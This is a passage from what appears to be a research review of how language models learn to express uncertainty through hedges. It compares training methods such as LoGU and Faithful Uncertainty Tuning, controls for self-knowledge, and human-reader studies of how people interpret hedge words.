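| Usual difficulty | Hedges fit about as well | Hedges stop tracking difficulty | The model treats both alike |
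| Copied style | No difference | No difference | The model treats both alike |

A single model could do some of each.

### Training on another model's errors

LoGU normally builds its training data from the errors of the model being trained. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues instead trained Llama 3 8B on data made from Mistral 7B's answers. The training answers hedge or omit the claims Mistral got wrong and assert the claims it got right, regardless of Llama's own knowledge. The table gives the results for biographies, with the numbers of correct claims calculated as before.

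| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Correct / false claims | Uncertain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.9% | 22.0 / 20.4 | no hedges |
| SFT, Llama's own errors | 58.5% | 16.2 / 11.5 | 69.7% |
| SFT, Mistral's errors | 46.8% | 12.7 / 14.4 | 69.6% |
| SFT and DPO, Llama's own errors | 71.4% | 12.1 / 4.8 | 70.9% |
| SFT and DPO, Mistral's errors | 69.2% | 13.2 / 5.9 | 68.1% |

SFT on Mistral's data made Llama less accurate. But its uncertain accuracy, the share of hedged facts it gets wrong when asked directly, was the same as after SFT on its own data.

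Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT works with any model's data, while DPO needs the model's own answers. The DPO results point in this direction, but the differences were small. With Mistral's data, accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower and uncertain accuracy 2.2 to 3.4 points lower across biographies, LongFact and WildHallu.

Before training, 48.1% of Llama's claims in biographies were false, as were 14.5% on LongFact and 25.6% on WildHallu, and random hedges would score roughly these percentages. On all three sets, hedges learned from Mistral's errors improved on random hedging by about 90% as much as hedges learned from Llama's own errors did. Most of what LoGU teaches about where to hedge is therefore not specific to one model.

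This result fits well with the explanation that Llama hedges facts that models usually find difficult, but it doesn't rule out that Llama uses its own uncertainty. If both models fail on mostly the same obscure facts, Llama could learn from Mistral's errors to hedge whenever its own recall is weak. Facts that only one of the models knows would help distinguish the two explanations. Llama would be following general difficulty if it hedged the facts that only Mistral gets wrong, and its own uncertainty if it hedged the facts that only Llama gets wrong. The published averages combine these cases with all the others.

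The fall in accuracy after SFT probably comes more from the assertions than from the hedges. Llama lost 42% of its correct claims but only 29% of its false ones. Mistral's answers contain true details that Llama can't recall, and training on them may have made Llama more likely to invent similar details. Training on biographies written with retrieved documents had a similar effect in the FLAME experiments.

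### Which facts the models hedge

Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the hedges in biographies into eight categories, such as dates, places, occupations and achievements. Dates made up 26% of Mistral's hedges and 39% of Llama's. Models that were only instructed to express uncertainty hedged more vaguely, often about someone's personal life, as in "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life."

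Dates would make up a large share of the hedged claims if a model hedged according to how difficult each kind of claim usually is. They might make up the same share if it consulted its own uncertainty, because exact dates are hard to recall. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often each model gets dates wrong and whether it hedges the right ones. For example, a model that got 60% of dates wrong and hedged every date would have an uncertain accuracy of 60% on dates, even if it couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

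Yang and colleagues found that no category of fact dominated among the unjustified hedges, which is a small clue to how the models choose what to hedge. If the models simply hedged every date, many of those hedges would be about dates. The models therefore probably use something more specific than the type of fact, though they could still be relying on how well known the person is.

The training data may also have favoured hedging on dates. The prompt for rewriting claims includes suggested phrases like "I am not sure when/where/how/what", and its first example replaces a birth date with an admission of not knowing it.

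### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

To test the copied-style explanation, researchers can keep the number of hedges fixed and change only where they occur. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. Then they made three training sets:

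- One gave the correct answer to every question.
- Another gave the correct answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
- The control set contained just as many "I don't know" answers, but placed them without regard to familiarity.

On new questions, the model trained on correct answers made more mistakes as familiarity fell. The model that had seen "I don't know" only on unfamiliar questions said it more often instead. The control model said it equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So it matters where the hedges appear in the training data, and a model can learn to hedge more on unfamiliar questions rather than just hedge occasionally.

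Kang and colleagues explain this through the training loss. When a model can't learn the right answer to an unfamiliar question, it can still reduce its loss with the best answer that ignores the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the training signal for example $i$, and $L$ the loss. For SFT, the solution is the mix of answers that appears among the unfamiliar examples. The model then falls back on this mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

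A multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that a model's fallback response to unfamiliar questions need not have anything to do with doubt. They chose training questions so that the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. The trained model still tended to answer familiar questions correctly, but on unfamiliar ones its predictions approached an even split between B and C. Training seems to attach "I don't know" to unfamiliar input in the same way.

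Reinforcement learning produced a similar result. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or declining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for declining was 0, it declined them. Answering then had a higher expected reward than declining only if the probability $p$ of being right was above 0.6, because the average reward for an answer is $2p - 3(1-p)$.

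One result on long answers seems at first to conflict with the LoGU swap. Kang and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B and trained two *reward models*, which score text during reinforcement learning. One learned from Llama's own answers and the other from GPT-3.5's, with FActScore used to label both sets. Training with the first reward model raised the share of true facts from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. Training with the second raised the shares to only 53% and 54%.

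The source of the answers clearly mattered here. GPT-3.5 can recall many facts that Llama 2 7B can't, so details in its answers that are unfamiliar to Llama are often true, and the reward model learns to reward them. In Llama's own answers, unfamiliar details are mostly false. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are closer in ability, which may be why exchanging their data did so little harm. Swapping data with a much stronger model might have harmed LoGU more.

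### Varying only the share of known claims

In 2026, Becker and colleagues ran a related test on human-written answers. They made three training sets for Qwen3 4B using the labels from Recall Rewrite, which queries the base model about each claim. Each set used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in whether the factual claims kept in the ordinary answers were all known to the model, half known or all unknown.

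| Known claims in the training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused (of 500) | Supported share, biographies | WildHallu requests refused (of 500) | Supported share, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

Each model was trained on the same number of refusals, yet they refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Copying style can't easily explain this difference. A better explanation is that a model can learn to refuse when a subject is unfamiliar only if its other training answers stay within what it knows, because otherwise it sees unfamiliar claims in both refusals and ordinary answers.

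Part of the gain in accuracy came from refusing to write about obscure people. With refusals excluded, the three models' biographies have FActScores of 47%, 37% and 38%. The first model's choice of whom to write about still raises its score, so the score doesn't prove that the model also omitted more false claims about the same people.

Making half the claims unknown did nearly as much harm as making all of them unknown. One remaining difference between the training sets was that the answers with only known claims were longer. This is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy, because longer answers usually leave more room for errors. The experiment covers one base model and one dataset.

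Neither Kang and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues separate a model's own uncertainty from how hard a question is for models in general. A question that Llama 2 7B gets wrong 12 times out of 12 is probably hard for other models too. Becker and colleagues have released the Recall Rewrite data for Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, so other researchers could train each model on the other's data and look at how it hedges the claims that only one of the two models knows.

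### Where Faithful Uncertainty Tuning fails

The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* works only if fine-tuning leaves the model's answer frequencies nearly unchanged. To check this, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per PopQA question from OLMo 2 13B before training and 20 after it, and grouped them by meaning. With $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ for the shares of answers in group $c$ before and after training, they computed the *total variation distance*,

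$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|.$$

If the answers about Jonas Dahl's birthplace went from 60% Aarhus, 25% Odense and 15% Copenhagen to 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance would be 0.10. Chance alone can produce a distance that large. For a model that always splits 60–40 between two answers, two sets of 20 samples differ by about 0.12 on average. To account for this, Eikema and colleagues also compared two sets of samples from the untrained model. The distances after training were only slightly larger than the distances between those two sets, and with appended hedges the shift was smaller than the shift from adding an instruction to express uncertainty. This supports their claim that training mostly preserves the model's answers on average, though 20 samples are too few to detect moderate changes on a single question.

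They also examined answers with a faithfulness below 0.5, whose hedges fitted the samples badly. With woven-in hedges, 50 of 932 answers scored this low. With appended hedges, 196 did, and 141 of these contained "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible". The model used these two phrases about 450 times, so almost a third of the uses were badly wrong. A phrase this strong can score below 0.5 only if at least half of the samples are compatible with the answer. A reader who took these hedges literally would therefore reject answers that the model gives fairly consistently.

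Another 94 woven-in answers were less faithful than the untrained model's (some may also be among the 50). "Very likely" and "certain" were unusually common in this group, which Eikema and colleagues interpret as overstated certainty. The definition of faithfulness suggests the opposite. An untrained answer without hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so with a sample agreement of $C$ its error is $1 - C$. If training leaves $C$ unchanged, a hedged answer with decisiveness $D$ can have a larger error only if

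$$D < 2C - 1.$$

Since $2C - 1$ is never greater than $C$, a hedge that does worse than no hedge must sound less certain than the samples justify. "Very likely", at a decisiveness of about 0.85, does worse than no hedge only when agreement among the samples is above 0.925. Many of these failures are therefore hedges that sound slightly too uncertain on answers that needed almost no hedging.

The type of question alone can't explain the hedges. About 84% of the test questions ask for a person, such as a film's director, but the woven-in model used all nine hedges on these questions and gave a badly unfaithful answer to only 6% of them. It must have used a more specific cue, but it is unclear whether that cue was its recall of the director or the obscurity of the film.

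### Hedges in models without this training

In 2024, Yona and colleagues found little relation between hedges and sample agreement in models without special training. But they interpreted each hedge as a human reader would. If a model always used "perhaps" for answers that it gives 90% of the time, the word would still be informative.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the sample agreement of all sentences containing a given hedge and used this average to predict the agreement of new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase can go with quite different levels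 of agreement in different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar levels of agreement, which by itself keeps the errors small.

The models were better at ranking their hedges than at using each one for a fixed level of confidence. Qwen3 32B's rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88, but most of that came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models are fairly consistent about whether to hedge but much less consistent about which hedge to use.

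*Reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering, give the clearest evidence of copied style. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, and also from a combination of token probabilities and hidden states, the vectors that carry information from one layer to the next. These are the averages on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

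| | Decisiveness of the wording | Confidence, token probabilities | Confidence, hidden states and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

After reasoning training, both models sounded far less certain, and Gani and colleagues observed more hesitation, self-questioning and correction in the text. The models had learned these habits from another model's reasoning, without a matching change in their own confidence. Llama's measured confidence rose slightly, and one of Qwen's two confidence measures fell by much less than its decisiveness. These measurements cover the chain of thought, where "wait" may mark a change of approach rather than doubt about a fact, so they don't show that the final answers are equally misleading.

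The same wording can also look fairly faithful or almost unrelated to the model's uncertainty, depending on how that uncertainty is measured. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in a third way, by restarting the reasoning from each step ten times and checking whether the continuations agreed with the original step. Averaged over whole chains of thought, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with this agreement measure.

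The summary scores of DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B aren't enough to tell whether their hedges reflect their own knowledge. The two models averaged 0.66 to 0.78 on a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses. A model that always uses the same hedge can score 0.75 on the original measure, and could score higher on a narrower range.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model can have information about what it knows without expressing it in words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had no training on human feedback. GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) was 2.5 times as high for invented history as for real history, yet its answers didn't express more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions. A model trained on classical Chinese texts used uncertain wording more often on familiar subjects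 (8.3% of answers) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because such phrases are part of the style of those texts. With only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions for GPT-2, the test could have missed a small effect. Still, the results suggest that ordinary pretraining doesn't connect the internal signal to the wording, while experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can.

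That signal may be cruder than a check on each fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seems to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. Hedges based on name recognition would depend on the model's own knowledge, but not on its knowledge of the particular fact. The model might hedge every claim about Ilse Varga, even when it could recall the details, and make claims about Albert Einstein without hedging when it couldn't recall the relevant facts.

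Hidden states can also show uncertainty that doesn't appear in repeated answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty, gives an example from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example doesn't show how common such cases are. If they are common, they are a drawback of training on sample agreement, which would label this answer "certain" and teach the model to ignore a useful sign of uncertainty.

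Researchers often read a model's hidden states with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right. A high score doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because hidden states also encode the topic and the probe could have learned which topics are hard.

### A control for self-knowledge

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses sample agreement both to choose the training hedges and to score the results. A high score on new questions shows that the model has learned to predict agreement, but not what it bases the prediction on. Suppose half the test questions are about obscure people and have an agreement of 0.2 or 0.4, and the other half are about famous people and have an agreement of 0.8 or 1.0. A model could use only the person's fame and express a confidence of 0.3 for obscure people and 0.9 for famous ones. It would always be off by 0.1, so its faithfulness would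 be 0.9, even though it used no information about individual facts.

Testing with a different signal, as LoGU does, removes the circularity but not this problem, because obscure facts tend to fail both the fact-check and the short questions.

A better control is to ask whether another model could have placed the hedges equally well. Take two models, and train each to predict the sample agreement of both on the same questions. Let $S_{ij}$ be how well model $i$ predicts model $j$. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

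$$A = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{11} - S_{21}) + (S_{22} - S_{12})\bigr].$$

If one model is the better predictor, its extra skill raises one difference and lowers the other by about the same amount, so it cancels out. Both models have access to usual difficulty, so relying on it alone would give $A = 0$. A clearly positive $A$ would be evidence that each model has information about itself that the other lacks.

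Researchers have run similar comparisons outside hedging, with conflicting results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each would answer MMLU questions correctly. Given only the question, neither was better at predicting itself, and their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well.

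Their other results are more convincing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight models' answers, each marked right or wrong. It predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on Llama's answers. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 27B were 0.87 and 0.81. Much of the information that predicts correctness is therefore common to many models.

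In *Looking Inward* (2024), however, every model tested predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained on that behaviour did. For example, GPT-4o trained on Llama 70B's behaviour predicted it less accurately than Llama did. This result may differ from those on correctness because correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Agreement among a model's samples is a kind of behaviour, so hedges trained on it seem more likely to draw on self-knowledge than hedges trained on verdicts of correctness.

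For long answers, both models should be given the same biography up to the claim being tested, because Xiao and colleagues found that the wording of an answer helps predict whether it is right. The most useful claims would be of the same type, concern equally well-known people, and have high agreement in one model but low agreement in the other.

Researchers could also change what the model knows by continuing pretraining on texts that give the birth years of 100 obscure people but don't mention their prizes or contain any examples of hedging. If the model's hedges reflect its own knowledge of each fact, it should stop hedging those birth years and continue to hedge the prizes. A model that hedges according to how difficult each kind of fact usually is would continue to hedge both, and one that relies on name recognition might stop hedging both.

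## Studies with human readers

A hedge is only useful if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Most tests so far have used a language model as the reader, but three research groups also showed their trained models' answers to people. Band et al. asked these readers for forecasts, which can be compared with the truth, while Yang et al. and Liu et al. asked for opinions of the text.

### Forecasts from hedged paragraphs

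Band and colleagues define calibration by what a reader concludes. A model is calibrated for a given person if, when that person reads its text and then gives answers a 70% chance of being right, those answers are right 70% of the time.

Band and colleagues used crowdworkers as readers. In a first test, 117 of them read three paragraphs about one trivia question, and 32 interpreted the paragraphs as expected. Those 32 took a second test lasting about an hour, and the best 15 went on to the main task. The researchers later discarded the work of five whose readings had begun to differ widely from Claude 2's, which left ten people.

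The main task covered 1,008 TriviaQA questions, each with three paragraphs from different versions of Llama 2 7B. The workers had to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew about the topic. They picked out the answer that was most likely according to the paragraph, entered its probability, and marked whether it was right. For the paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel, a worker would enter 75% for *Treasure Island* and mark it as right. The table compares the workers with Claude, which read paragraphs for all 11,313 test questions.

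| Llama 2 7B | People, accuracy | People, ECE | Claude, accuracy | Claude, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers, no hedges | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Summary distillation and reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

Hedging hardly changed how often the readers' top answer was right, but it greatly changed how sure they were of it. They took the unhedged paragraphs as certain and were wrong 40% of the time. With the hedged paragraphs from the final model, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged about 12 points. With all three models, readers were 3.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than Claude. This may be because the smaller set of questions was harder, or because the workers were stricter about which answers count as the same.

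Claude matched people better on average than on individual paragraphs. For the two hedging models, its confidence correlated only moderately with the workers' (0.62 to 0.63). The workers agreed more closely with one another (0.72 after summary distillation and 0.89 after reinforcement learning), though these figures come from only about 50 questions. Discarding the five workers who disagreed most with Claude probably made the match look closer than it was. A simulated reader therefore seems good enough for comparing models, but not for predicting how a person will read a particular paragraph.

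The test measures reading more than forecasting, because the workers could see the correct answer when they gave their probabilities. Seeing it may have influenced them despite the instructions. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, as were all the examples in the workers' instructions, so the results are weak evidence about how people interpret words like "probably".

Better forecasts should lead to better decisions. Suppose a reader can either act on an answer or hold back. Acting on a wrong answer costs 1, acting on a right one costs nothing, and holding back costs $\beta$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $1-p$ on average, so it is worthwhile when

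$$p > 1 - \beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the reader should act only on answers that are more than 70% likely to be right. Someone who takes every unhedged paragraph as certain will always act, with an average loss of 0.40 per question, compared with 0.30 for never acting. Band and colleagues prove that if a reader's confidence in the top answer is perfectly calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower loss. But they did not ask the workers to make such choices.

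### Ratings of helpfulness and wording

Yang and colleagues had three raters with computer science degrees score answers to 100 requests for biographies and other factual texts. The answers came from four versions of Mistral 7B: the original, the original with an instruction to express uncertainty, and two LoGU models, one trained on data meant to have 20% of its claims hedged and the other on data meant to have 60%. The raters scored helpfulness and fluency from 1 to 5. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

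The 20% model was rated the most helpful, and its fluency rating was only slightly below the original model's. The 60% model was rated noticeably lower on both. Raters also reported that a hedge can draw attention to something important the model doesn't know, such as a person's date of birth.

However, the raters saw each claim highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and had to judge helpfulness by the proportions of each. An answer with far more false claims than correct ones was supposed to get a 2, and a mostly correct answer with clearly explained uncertainty a 4. False claims outnumber correct ones in Mistral's original biographies but not after LoGU training, so the raters could hardly have preferred the originals, and their helpfulness ratings largely repeat the fact-check. Ordinary users see no highlighting and might find the longer, more detailed originals more helpful.

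The comparison also lacked a version that leaves out doubtful claims without hedging any, so it can't show whether readers are better off with "I am not sure when she was born" or with no mention of the date. LoGU's training targets, however, contain both hedges and omissions.

Liu and colleagues compared the wording of answers from RLMF and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which they treat as the strongest baseline. In RLMF, a second model turns confidence scores into hedges. Raters received 120 questions, each with three answers from each system and a description of the user. The user was a student preparing for a general knowledge exam, a doctoral student checking background for a publication, or a consultant advising clients on sensitive topics. For each of four criteria, the raters chose the better system or declared a tie.

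| Criterion | What the raters judged | RLMF preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Whether the hedges vary in wording and position | 98% |
| Naturalness | Whether the hedges read like fluent human writing | 98% |
| Helpfulness | Whether the hedges help the user decide how far to rely on the answer | 95% |
| Suitability | Whether the hedges fit the user and the setting | 96% |

Liu and colleagues report an average win rate of 96% for RLMF, with close agreement among raters (0.93). The raters were told not to let the correctness of the answers affect their choice, so RLMF's wins are evidence of better wording, not of more accurate answers or better-placed hedges. The helpfulness rating, too, was only the raters' opinion of what would help an imagined user.

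The format also favoured RLMF. FUT uses only nine hedging phrases, and the repetition is obvious when three of its answers appear side by side, whereas a user normally sees one answer at a time. Raters were told to mark down formulaic hedges. Repetition might even help regular users, since they could learn the meanings of nine phrases through experience more easily than those of a hundred.

### What a hedge word means to different people

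To turn a probability into a hedge, or a hedge back into a probability, researchers need to know how people understand the words. The usual method is to ask people for a number for each phrase and average the replies. When Band and colleagues scored biographies, they used ten averages from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten. FUT has its own table, which assigns phrases to levels of sample agreement. Four phrases appear in both:

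| Hedge | Sample agreement in FUT | Probability in Wallsten's table |
|---|---|---|
| almost impossible | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| unlikely | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| possible | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| likely | 0.56 or 0.67 | 0.75 |

A reader who gives the words the meanings in Wallsten's table would take all four FUT hedges as more extreme than the samples justify. "Likely" would sound 8 to 19 points too certain, and "possible" 14 points too uncertain. The model could therefore mislead this reader even if it reproduced its training targets perfectly.

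Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of ratings for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They criticise earlier work, including that of Yona and colleagues, for checking its numbers against a list of only 18 phrases. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote hedged answers to 200 factual questions at five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Crowdworkers then rated how confident 10,000 of these answers sounded, from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

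The ratings varied widely, even though Tao and colleagues had already rejected workers who failed control questions. Some of the remaining workers gave refusals such as "I can't definitively answer that" a 100 instead of the 0 that the instructions required. Tao and colleagues therefore calculated the mean and standard deviation at each level using only ratings from workers who had rated refusals correctly. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level.

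The filter kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or 26%. If all the workers had varied as much as the careful ones, and their ratings had followed a bell curve, it would have kept about 68%. Carelessness probably explains part of the difference, but the filter can't separate a careless worker from a careful one who understands "fairly sure" differently. It also removes answers that most people read as either more confident or less confident than others at the same level.

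The final set contains the 1,622 answers that kept at least three ratings. Of these, 988 come from the moderate level and only 64 from the high level, so the set is of little use for studying how people read confident claims. It is a reasonable guide to what typical hedges mean on average, but it hides much of the disagreement between readers.

Tao and colleagues used the ratings to test automatic ways of scoring hedges. They report mean squared errors, and the square roots give the typical error in points out of 100:

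| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues' decisiveness prompt, with GPT-5 | 17 |
| Direct request for a confidence score, with GPT-5 | 14 |
| Small model trained on confidence levels assigned by language models | 9 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

The small models score a whole question set in about a second, while GPT-5 takes about ten minutes. The errors matter because faithfulness scores usually depend on a language model's estimate of how certain an answer sounds. If that estimate is typically off by 17 points, people may not notice a small difference in faithfulness between two training methods. Even the best small model predicts the average of the filtered ratings, not how any particular person will read a sentence.

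### What one fixed table does to a training target

Suppose three people read that Ilse Varga was "probably" born in Szeged. One takes "probably" to mean 60%, another 75% and the third 90%. The table used for training equates the word with 75%, and the claims the model marks this way are true 75% of the time. The readers' average interpretation matches that rate, but the first reader is 15 points too doubtful and the third is 15 points too trusting. If a decision requires at least 80% confidence, the third reader will act on claims that need checking. More training data would not fix this error, because it arises from readers interpreting the same word differently.

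Percentages avoid most of this problem, which may explain why Band and colleagues' workers agreed so closely about the final model's paragraphs. Developers can also keep the table out of the trained model, as RLMF does, and adapt the hedges to each group of users. FUT would need new training targets and another round of fine-tuning for each group. LoGU's admissions of ignorance don't require a table.

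### Trust, reliance and decisions

Tao and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people relied more on an AI system when it appeared more confident. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy on the task. These benefits depend on reliable hedging, because people who go by apparent confidence also tend to accept a false claim that sounds certain and doubt a true one that is needlessly hedged.

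Lower reliance is not always an improvement. Suppose a model makes 60 true and 40 false claims, and a reader accepts 90% of each, so 60% of the accepted claims are true. Vague hedges might make the reader more suspicious of everything and accept only 60% of each, but the share of accepted claims that are true would stay the same. Well-placed hedges might instead lead the reader to accept 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which would raise that share to 80%. To show that hedges help, a study therefore has to measure reliance on true and false claims separately.

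None of the tests of trained models measured the decisions readers make from long answers that mix hedged and unhedged claims. Band and colleagues came closest, since their paragraphs contain several confidence statements, but each worker judged only the answer to one question and took no action based on it. The ratings from the other two groups are evidence of what readers prefer, but readers may prefer a text that doesn't help them make better decisions.

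Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same biography in three versions: unhedged, hedged, and with the doubtful claims removed. People would have a limited number of searches and would choose which facts to use in a short article and which to look up first. The researchers would count the errors that ended up in the articles, the true facts left out, and the searches used on claims that were already correct. Asking the same people about those facts a week later would show whether they remembered the hedges or only the claims.
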